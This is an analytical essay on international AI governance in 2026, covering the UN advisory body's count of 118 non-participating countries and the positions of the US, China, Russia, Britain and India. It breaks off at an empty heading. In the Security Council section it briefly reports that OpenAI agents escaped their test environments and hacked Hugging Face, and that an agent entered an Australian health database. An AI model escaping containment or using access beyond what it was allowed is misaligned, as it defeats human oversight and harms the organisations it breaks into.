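Money is one reason for the shortage. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, compares public budgets with private spending. Britain initially gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, and the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026 alone.

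The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Much of that capital spending pays for data centres and chips, and an inspector does not need to own a data centre to test a model. Salaries are a bigger obstacle, because regulators compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

### Consensus and ratification

International negotiators also face a constraint that national legislators do not, because no majority can bind a state that refuses to join a treaty. UN negotiators therefore usually look for a text that every government can accept, and they soften or remove provisions until no state objects. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the danger as negotiation down to the lowest common denominator, a criticism that others have made of the 2024 Global Digital Compact.

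The Compact's wording gives the criticism some support. Chesterman notes that states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, told a Geneva summit in July 2026 that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). At the same event, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Both know the negotiations well, but officials also have a reason to lower expectations of their own institutions.

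Seeking consensus weakens agreements more reliably than it delays them. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, probably because neither body can oblige a state to do anything. A weak agreement may still be a useful start. Chesterman notes that international human rights norms grew in part because governments deliberately began with undemanding commitments that many states could join.

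Ratification delays treaties even after negotiations end. The Council of Europe convention is still waiting for ratifications, although a much smaller group than the UN's 193 members drafted it, so bargaining among all those states cannot explain the delay. It is unclear from the treaty records whether national procedures are slow or governments have lost interest, and each problem would need a different response.

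### Commercial and strategic rivalry

Companies have commercial reasons to resist rules. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Bengio and colleagues add that many harms fall on people other than the developer and its customers, so the developer bears only part of the harm an unsafe product causes. Disclosure rules can also expose trade secrets. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million.

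Governments often take up these concerns because they want their own companies to succeed. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France and Germany cited competitiveness and successfully pressed for weaker requirements on foundation models, the large general models behind many AI products. Rivalry can therefore weaken a law even within a bloc with a parliament, courts and a long record of regulating together.

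Wilkinson and colleagues think rivalry between the United States and China is a greater obstacle to global rules. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them through domestic law, so it has little reason to accept treaty limits. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Without verification, each country would have to trust the other to comply.

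Other governments have reasons not to press the United States and China for strict rules. Many middle powers and developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about secure access to it than about strict rules. European leaders, worried about growth and a backlash from Washington, have shifted their focus towards competitiveness.

Wilkinson and colleagues name three further barriers: weak international institutions, companies' advantage over regulators in money and information, and a loss of shared facts and values. The case for the loss of shared facts is the least convincing. Much of their evidence concerns falling public trust within democracies, which is different from governments disagreeing about AI. Rivalry between governments also has not prevented experts from agreeing on much of the evidence. In July 2026 the United Nations Panel, which includes scientists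 from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, published a report that its members broadly agreed on, though their governments may still dispute the findings.

The Chatham House paper also says that competition has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill. That was too strong even as a forecast, since governments met for the first Global Dialogue four months later. American policy has also shifted slightly. Chesterman reports that cybersecurity concerns led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, although companies take part voluntarily. Neither development produced a binding international rule, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider such rules nearly impossible at present.

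Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing becomes too great to ignore. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for example, led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. Chesterman also believes that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, but he mentions the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a case in which governments acted quickly. Crises do not reliably lead to progress, however, and Wilkinson and colleagues describe the international response to COVID-19 as disjointed.

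### Is "law lag" real?

Some legal scholars reject the idea that law is in a race with technology. Bennett Moses (2007) observes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that the metaphor treats both as having a measurable stage of progress, and she found nothing in the literature to justify this. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no new law.

Bennett Moses identifies four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change. Governments may need a special law to restrict or encourage the technology. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies, as when an AI agent causes harm and the developer, the application builder and the user could all be responsible. A rule may also cover too much or too little. For example, the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, read literally, made it punishable by jail to share a password with a spouse. Finally, a rule may be obsolete because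 its justification has disappeared, as would happen to thresholds for training compute if they stopped tracking capability.

Legislatures do not have to solve all of these problems, because courts can settle how an old rule applies and agencies can revise their regulations. Chesterman argues that AI mostly changes activities that fall within existing jurisdictions, and that governments can deal with bias and unsafe products largely by enforcing human rights and product liability law. For the narrower gaps that remain, he wants firm limits on AI that people could not control or contain, and rules that make AI systems' actions traceable to a person, company or state.

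In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Jones (2017) argues that nothing about a technology forces the law to change. If technology did, the same invention should lead to the same legal response wherever people adopted it. She looked for this pattern in the history of the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones, and did not find it.

One of her examples is the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. The United States granted a patent on it. Canada refused, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that inventors could not patent higher animals, although the two countries' patent laws used almost identical language. Judges and officials disagreed about how new the mouse was and whether the law should treat it like any other invention. On this view, calling the law late assumes a particular answer about what the law should have done.

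Jones shows that legal responses vary, but not that they arrive in time. A country that is free to choose its response can still take too long. Canada's ruling came nine years after the United States resumed granting patents on animals in 1993.

The objection applies most strongly to the pacing problem, because it denies that new technology automatically leaves a gap in the law. It also makes the evidence dilemma less severe, because courts can order compensation under existing law for harms that no regulator foresaw. This remedy helps less when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular design choice, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues raise, and it hardly helps at all after a catastrophe.

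Information asymmetry and the shortage of staff remain problems when a court or agency applies an old law, because it still needs facts and people who understand them. Consensus and ratification remain obstacles to any new treaty. If delay is a choice, the argument about rivalry becomes stronger, because commercial and strategic competition are plausible reasons to delay.

The objection is also weaker internationally than within a country. Bennett Moses relies on courts, agencies and law reform bodies to keep the law up to date. Few international bodies have comparable authority, and none of those set up for AI can give orders to a company.

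### Which causes have the best evidence?

Each of these causes matters only if the condition exists and it delays or weakens rules. The table ranks the six causes by how directly the evidence supports both points.

| Cause | Does the condition exist? | Does it delay or weaken rules? | Whom does it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus and ratification | Yes, from treaty records and UN practice | Yes: a finished treaty is waiting for ratifications | International negotiators |
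| Information asymmetry | Yes, from disclosure practices and experiments on models | Probably, but the effect on timing is an inference | Any regulator, with added difficulty between states |
| Commercial and strategic rivalry | Yes, though accounts of American and Chinese motives are interpretation | In part: France and Germany weakened the AI Act | Commercial rivalry affects any regulator; strategic rivalry mainly affects treaties |
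| Shortage of technical staff | Probably, from the UN Panel and a review of 24 countries | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Any regulator |
| Evidence dilemma | Yes for catastrophic risks, much less for fraud | Plausible, but governments also fail to act on good evidence | Any regulator |
| Pacing problem | Disputed | A few clear examples, such as compute thresholds | Any regulator |

Rivalry's rank among the six explanations is the most debatable. It may well be the most important, but this is hard to establish because governments rarely document their motives as clearly as their ratifications.

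Lawmakers in the EU, Japan and South Korea faced the same fast-moving technology, incomplete evidence, secretive developers and shortage of experts as international negotiators, but they still passed laws. The EU has adopted the AI Act, Japan has a law to promote AI, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that these difficulties cannot fully explain why no binding global rules exist. The need for every state's consent and the rivalry between the largest powers are better explanations.

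The general causes better explain why rules are weak once they exist, because even a treaty would depend on national institutions to carry it out.

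## Are 118 countries really outside AI governance?

Weak national institutions may also help explain why many governments had no part in making international AI rules. The UN Secretary-General set up an expert advisory body in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reports that 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, were parties to none of seven particular initiatives. People most often quote a broader claim based on this report, that 118 countries are outside AI governance.

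### How the advisory body counted

The sample consisted of:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 offshoot that grew to 29 governments (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul summit's ministerial declaration (2024)

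A country counted as a party only if it had endorsed the relevant text itself. Belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough. The advisory body also left out regional initiatives, so the AI strategy that African Union ministers endorsed in 2024 could not count for any African country.

Seven countries were parties to every initiative in the sample: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 were parties to at least one, but 44 of those were parties to only one or two. The remaining 118 were parties to none, and they were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

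| UN regional group | Countries | Parties to none | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The choice of initiatives largely determined which countries would be in all seven. Only G7 members could be, because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers. Several of the others were closely related. The G20 took its principles from the OECD, and the Seoul summit followed from Bletchley. A government outside one initiative was therefore likely to be outside the related ones too.

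The rule also favored Europe. All 46 members of the Council of Europe helped draft its convention, as did ten other UN members, so this one entry covers 56 of the 75 countries with any participation. The lone Eastern European outsider must be Belarus, the only country in that group that belongs to neither the Council of Europe nor the G20. Only 20 states have since signed the convention, so if the advisory body had counted signatures instead of participation in drafting, it would probably have found more than 118 outsiders.

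### The UN texts it left out

The advisory body excluded three UN texts from its sample: UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The United States led the first resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China initiated the second, on building AI capacity. The Assembly adopted the US-led resolution unanimously, so adding it alone to the sample would have cut the number of countries in none of the initiatives from 118 to zero.

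This doesn't make the count wrong. The advisory body listed the omitted texts in a note, and its chart clearly refers to non-UN initiatives. It wanted to show that no initiative outside the UN was global. Still, leaving them out suited its recommendations, which included a scientific panel and a policy dialogue under the UN.

A count of zero would also have been misleading, because when the Assembly adopts a text unanimously, a government can be among its supporters without having helped write it.

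### Kerry's objection

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argues in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024) that the count overlooks indirect participation. He was working from a leaked draft, a month before the final report appeared. The G7, for example, invites leaders from the African Union and elsewhere to its summits, and by May 2024 a "Friends Group" of 53 nations had endorsed its Hiroshima process.

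Kerry also names 19 countries from the Global South that take part in the OECD's work, the Global Partnership, the Friends Group or the Bletchley process. The advisory body had already counted 16 of them, because they belonged to the G20, adhered to the OECD principles or signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the list helps his case less than it seems to. The other three are Brunei, Laos and Thailand.

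The Friends Group is a better argument against the figure of 118. The advisory body would have counted fewer countries as outsiders if it had used that group's membership instead of the G7 ministers' statement.

The value of indirect participation depends on who decides what a text says. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas and negotiating commitments, even in forums that also admit companies and civil society. A guest at a G7 summit may influence the discussion, but G7 members decide what the text says.

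Kerry also argues that the G7 naturally took the lead because its members are the countries where AI has advanced the most, with the most pressing need to act and the resources to do so. He adds that small, like-minded groups move faster than 193 governments with very different interests, which is one reason he prefers a network of overlapping forums to a larger UN role.

The argument about speed fits the G7's quick work on its code for developers, but the argument about technical leadership is much weaker. According to the United Nations Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The other six G7 members therefore produced at most 13 combined, far fewer than China, which is not in the G7.

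### The case for wider representation

The advisory body accepted that selective groups make sense early on, while governments are still experimenting and competing over norms. It argued that representation matters more as governance matures, partly for reasons of fairness. AI will affect people in every country, so their governments should have a say in the rules.

Who attends also affects what governments discuss. The advisory body thought the major initiatives had neglected subjects that matter most to some regions, such as access to computing power, control of training data and discrimination against marginalised groups. Governments prioritised capacity-building before the 2026 Global Dialogue, which is consistent with this complaint.

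The advisory body argues on practical grounds that AI incidents and weak rules in one country can affect others. It says any "red lines" governments might agree on will be enforceable only with worldwide support and monitoring. A group that leaves out most countries may therefore fail at its own goals, including safety.

This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* also reports that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. The Panel more recently estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. A limit on training frontier models would depend far more on those two countries than on the 118.

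Rules about how people use AI are different, because models also fail in countries that don't build them. The Panel notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also miss local patterns of misuse that testers in California or London could easily overlook, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

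UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), a chapter of a technology report by the UN's trade and development body, adds that many countries in the Global South supply the AI industry with content moderators and rare-earth metals. If their governments are absent from AI governance, working conditions and damage from mining may get little attention.

Kerry does not think these arguments establish a need for global governance. He says the draft called that need "irrefutable" without showing why, and that countries can cooperate globally without global rules. This distinction is useful because most of the benefits the advisory body expects from wider membership, such as shared learning and compatible national rules, require only cooperation. The clearest exception is enforceable red lines, which would also require global rules.

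### How "parties to none" became "absent"

UNCTAD's chapter repeated the finding accurately in 2025 and credited the advisory body, but its table of the seven initiatives lists the Hiroshima Friends Group instead of the G7 ministers' statement that the advisory body used. The accompanying press release, UNCTAD's *AI's $4.8 trillion future*, described the 118 countries as "absent from major AI governance discussions". UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) went further, describing them as missing from global discussions "altogether".

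These claims go much further. A country can take part in a discussion without endorsing any of the seven texts, and all 118 were members of the UN General Assembly when it adopted its resolutions on AI.

*Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, changed the meaning again by stating that 118 countries have neither proposed nor are "bound by any international AI policy instruments". Taken literally, this was true of far more than 118 countries in 2025, because six of the seven initiatives were never binding and the seventh, the Council of Europe convention, had not entered into force. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the 118 figure to "UN statistics", but the number comes from a one-off comparison of seven lists, not an official data series.

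In July 2026 the UN Panel wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". It cited UNCTAD, which had reused an existing count. That count was by then 22 months old, and the advisory body had warned that its analysis was "likely to be outdated within months". The Panel released its report on 1 July (United Nations, 2026), and five days later delegations from 163 countries began arriving at the first Global Dialogue.

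### How far the figure still holds

An exact update would require someone to match each country against the lists of every newer initiative. Simple arithmetic gives some limits, though.

The New Delhi Declaration is the closest equivalent to the texts in the original sample, because it belongs to the same series of summits as Bletchley and Seoul. It has 89 countries behind it. At most 75 of them can have been parties to one of the seven initiatives, so at least fourteen or so must come from the 118. The real number is higher if any of the 75 did not endorse the declaration. Bangladesh and Guatemala are two of the newcomers. (About 118 countries also attended the New Delhi summit, but that is a coincidence.)

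The same reasoning applied to the Global Dialogue gives a much larger number. If all 75 of the original participants sent delegations, about 88 of the 163 delegations came from the 118. This would not change the count under the advisory body's rule, because the Dialogue is a UN forum and has no text to endorse. But it means that most of the 118 have now taken part in a major discussion of AI governance, so the Panel's wording was out of date within a week.

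China's new AI organisation may have brought in other countries. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. These numbers can't simply be subtracted from 118, because the same country may be on several lists.

UN officials have sometimes overstated the change as well. In *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told Lennon that the Dialogue would let all 193 members take part "for the first time". UNESCO had already let nearly all of them take part in negotiating its Recommendation. The Dialogue adds a regular meeting devoted to AI governance.

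### No seat, no capacity, or no wish to join

The advisory body counted governments as non-parties whether they had refused to endorse a text or had never been invited to. Most of the 118 had never been invited. Ethiopia, for example, could not have signed a statement by G7 ministers or adopted principles for the G20. The Council of Europe chose which non-members could help draft its convention, and Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley.

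The OECD principles are an exception, because countries outside the OECD may adhere to them. The advisory body acknowledged this in a note, but doubted that letting countries sign on later would bring wide representation quickly enough. A government might stay out because it lacks the staff to consider the principles, sees no benefit, or dislikes endorsing a text that others wrote. The count doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

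Reasonable evidence suggests that some governments stay away because they lack capacity. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to UNCTAD, and a government without one may have little to negotiate for. The Panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them.

The Igarapé Institute points to the International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness index, on which advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. The index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and law, so it only indirectly measures whether a foreign ministry can follow several sets of AI talks at once. Resources are only part of the explanation. In the institute's data, only 46% of people in India were online, but the country had 25 AI initiatives,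 almost as many as France.

Inviting a country to take part in AI governance costs much less than giving it the means to do so. The advisory body estimated that providing basic AI skills, data and computing power to countries that lack them would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, and found no existing fund large enough. One UN development fund had opened a stream for digital projects in 2023 and had financed only one, worth $250,000. The Global Dialogue came with no new money, so it mainly helps countries that lacked an invitation. Some of the roughly thirty countries that missed its first session may have lacked the staff or travel budget, and others may not have been interested.

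Refusal is a poor explanation for the original 118, because a government has to be included in negotiations before it can turn down an agreement. It may explain a few cases since then, as about thirty countries attended the New Delhi summit without endorsing its declaration. The large powers whose refusals have attracted the most attention are all among the 75 countries that the advisory body counted as participants, and the United States was a party to all seven initiatives.

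## Which AI initiatives have the United States, China, Russia and others refused or joined?

Since the advisory body published its count in September 2024, the United States has refused to endorse a summit declaration, voted against the members of the UN's Scientific Panel and given notice that it will leave UNESCO. China has joined most of the texts open to it and founded its own organisation. Russia does not belong to most of the smaller groups and works mainly through the UN.

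The reasons behind these choices matter as much as the choices, because governments have sometimes refused the same text for nearly opposite reasons.

### The United States

Both Republican and Democratic administrations have joined international AI initiatives. Donald Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD and G20 principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Joe Biden's administration endorsed the G7 code and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature. The United States still adheres to the OECD principles and remains a signatory of the convention, though it shows no sign of ratifying it.

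The refusals began at the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, when the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. About sixty governments endorsed it, including those of France, China and India. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, which is the closest the administration came to publicly explaining its refusal.

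In July 2025 the administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. The decision is poor evidence about US AI policy, because the State Department's complaints were about UNESCO's social and cultural programmes, its work on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine. The United States was also not a member when UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2021, as it had left in 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023.

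At first the administration let the UN's AI bodies go ahead. No delegation asked for a vote when the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, though American delegates were evidently willing to vote alone at that meeting. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

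A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took a harder line at the Security Council. He said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked the General Assembly for a recorded vote on the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the Panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay and the United States voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights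 and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel, but its delegate objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped run a leading state-owned bank.

The result was very lopsided, though the tally makes support for the Panel look slightly stronger than it was, because 72 of the UN's 193 members neither voted nor abstained. Mexico and the G77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, said they regretted that there had been a vote at all.

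The American objection is weak against the Panel and the Dialogue as they now stand, but it makes more sense as a worry about where the process will lead. The Panel may not recommend policies and the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, so neither can "regulate or stifle" a technology, in the delegate's words. But the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on common understandings, and the Assembly can change both mandates in 2027. A government that wants no international rules therefore has some reason to object before the mandates expand.

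By September 2026 AI was one of the main subjects of the General Assembly's annual debate. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also announced that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence" and hoped other countries would do the same.

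The next day France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within reach of more people, which would make it a matter of international security. Recent incidents strengthened its case. The UN Panel had just published an account of how a group of OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

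Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was milder than his statement a year earlier, since he accepted that the dialogue would continue. American officials do take part. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The United States did not boycott the meeting, but it sent a working-level representative when it could have sent someone much more senior.

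According to press reports at the time, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, a year after it turned down the Paris declaration. Neither was binding, so legal force cannot explain the different decisions. Their content may explain them, though the administration has not publicly compared the two texts. The Paris declaration put inclusion and sustainability in its title, themes the administration dislikes in other UN and summit documents, while the New Delhi text gave more room to access and growth.

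### Pax Silica and the statement on AI opportunity

The administration's main alternative is Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition on supply chains. Ten partners joined at its June 2026 summit in Washington, according to Tanner and colleagues: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, the EU and Kazakhstan. More than twelve other countries took part as affiliates.

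Pax Silica has some funding, unlike most initiatives in this field. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using funds that Congress had originally provided for semiconductor security. The first project is a system for certifying the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals so that they can clear customs faster. It will start at Panama's ports and, if it works, expand to other members.

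The June summit also produced the joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who introduced it, argued that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Digital sovereignty is the idea that a country should control its own technology, from chips to software. Helberg offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative, in which a country is sovereign if it can contribute to new breakthroughs, and it relies on trusted partners for the rest.

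This doctrine suits the United States, which sells most of the technology, because governments that accept it will keep buying American chips and models. But the alternative is difficult, because very few countries could afford to build every layer themselves.

Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, said at the summit that more than twenty countries supported the statement. Tanner and colleagues later listed the United States and 34 others. Either more countries joined soon after Landau spoke, or the supporters were counted loosely.

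The US administration's decisions on Pax Silica, the New Delhi Declaration and UN votes are fairly consistent. It joins groups that it leads and signs texts with no specific commitments. It opposes UN bodies on AI, even those with no power, because it does not want governments to settle questions about AI at the UN.

### China

China has joined most of the initiatives open to it. It endorsed the G20 principles, UNESCO's Recommendation and the Bletchley and Paris declarations, and press reports list it among the supporters of the New Delhi Declaration. It also initiated the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity. The main exception is the Seoul summit, where China took part but did not endorse the ministers' statement.

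It has not joined three of the Western-led texts. It had no chance to help write the G7's code or to sign the Council of Europe convention. It could apply to adhere to the OECD principles but has not, although it accepted their substance through the G20.

Chinese officials want the UN to lead and the agenda to centre on development. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. The Center on International Cooperation says the Chinese and American speakers took opposite positions at the Security Council in September.

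Trump gave a different account on 24 September. Hours before he met President Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg points out that Xi's wording closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before.

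China's own institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted the idea in person at the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), when the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. The founding agreement, signed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, has 29 signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference, mainly from the Global South. The two figures are consistent if China is the 29th signatory.

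Roytburg describes the organisation's appeal to developing countries as a promise to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance, along with a collection of successful applications from more than twenty countries. These are offers of technology and expertise, not rules for developers.

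Some members value the offer. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American export controls on advanced chips and of safety rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones.

Even so, the organisation has attracted a minority of the countries it is meant for. It has 28 partners, which would be about a fifth of the G77's 134 members even if all 28 belonged to the bloc. The agreement was months old at the end of 2026, and more countries may join.

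It is hard to tell how far China's support for international rules goes, because no text it has joined limits what a Chinese company may build or lets a foreign inspector examine a Chinese model. The texts the United States has joined place no such limits or inspections on American companies either. As long as the United States resists stronger UN rules, China can speak in favour of oversight without saying which inspections it would accept.

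### Russia and the November 2026 vote

Russia endorsed the G20 principles and belongs to UNESCO and the UN, but it is outside most other initiatives. The G7 countries suspended it from their meetings in 2014, the Council of Europe expelled it in 2022, and Britain did not invite it to the Bletchley summit. Russia and the United States both voted against a UN resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In December 2024, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would develop AI with its BRICS partners, which include Brazil, India and China.

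The General Assembly is therefore the main place where Russia can shape an international text on AI. In November 2026, Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and gives every UN member a vote. The draft supported the Panel and the Dialogue and reviewed their first year. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. It also reports that the draft has 13 paragraphs, leaves out military uses, and calls for the protection of human rights throughout an AI system's life.

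Much of Russia's draft UN resolution on AI concerned development. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, lists technology transfer, linguistic and cultural diversity, digital sovereignty and narrower digital divides. The draft also affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating global discussion of AI.

Little of this was new, and governments had created both bodies without a vote fifteen months earlier. The committee still split, approving the draft by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release. The Russian accounts give 42 abstentions. The UN's figure is more likely to be right, and abstentions do not affect the result.

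Press accounts identify only some of the voters:

| Vote | Countries identified |
|---|---|
| For (79) | Russia and its four co-sponsors, Cuba, Mexico |
| Against (57) | United States, EU members, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay |
| Abstained (47) | Zambia |

If all 27 EU members voted together, the table accounts for 36 of the 57 votes against. It accounts for far fewer of the other votes and doesn't show how China and India voted.

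The United States and the EU opposed the draft for different reasons. The American delegate said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The delegate was probably referring to open-source software, because Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said critics had accused the drafters of paying it too much attention.

Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected to the procedure. It said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That process is presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Assembly may decide at that review whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. A resolution setting out priorities in 2026 would give its sponsors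 an early advantage. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote proved that the draft lacked consensus.

The EU was therefore defending arrangements that the United States would prefer did not exist. In February, the EU had welcomed the Panel's appointment on behalf of its members and 15 other countries, while the United States had voted against it. The two do not form a single Western bloc opposed to UN work on AI.

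Chumakov offered another explanation, that some states had opposed both giving priority to developing countries and expressing concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and states. He said Russia had already removed the most contentious provisions after complaints about parallel negotiations and selective quotation from the Dialogue's summary. He denied that Russia had wanted to break the consensus on AI. None of the objections that EconoTimes reports mentions aid to developing countries, but delegates seldom say openly that they oppose such aid.

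The vote also casts doubt on whether Russia spoke for the developing world. The G77 has 134 members and the draft received 79 votes in favour, so at least 55 members did not support a text that its sponsor presented as serving their interests. These countries can vote together in much larger numbers, since the committee approved a text on trade and development in the same batch of resolutions by 134 votes to 3. Zambia said it abstained because no one had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the two bodies' existing mandates.

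The draft goes to the full General Assembly in December. Since the same governments vote there, the result is unlikely to change much.

### The United Kingdom and India

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris declaration, but Britain's objections were almost the opposite of Vance's. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's wider record supports this explanation, since it started the summit series, signed the Council of Europe convention, adheres to the OECD principles and helped write the G7 code.

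Britain has also backed the UN Panel, with conditions. After the February vote, its delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Britain has joined the American coalition, Pax Silica, too, although it does not share the American view of the UN.

India has avoided choosing between the groups more successfully than any other large country. It endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, co-chaired the Paris summit, and joined Pax Silica while hosting the New Delhi summit in February 2026. France invited it to the G7 discussions in June. India also belongs to BRICS with China and Russia. It has not adhered to the OECD principles and cannot sign the Council of Europe convention.

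Joining several initiatives suits India, whose large technology industry relies on foreign chips and frontier models. None of the texts it has joined requires it to refuse another, so it has gained access and status while giving up little.

### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

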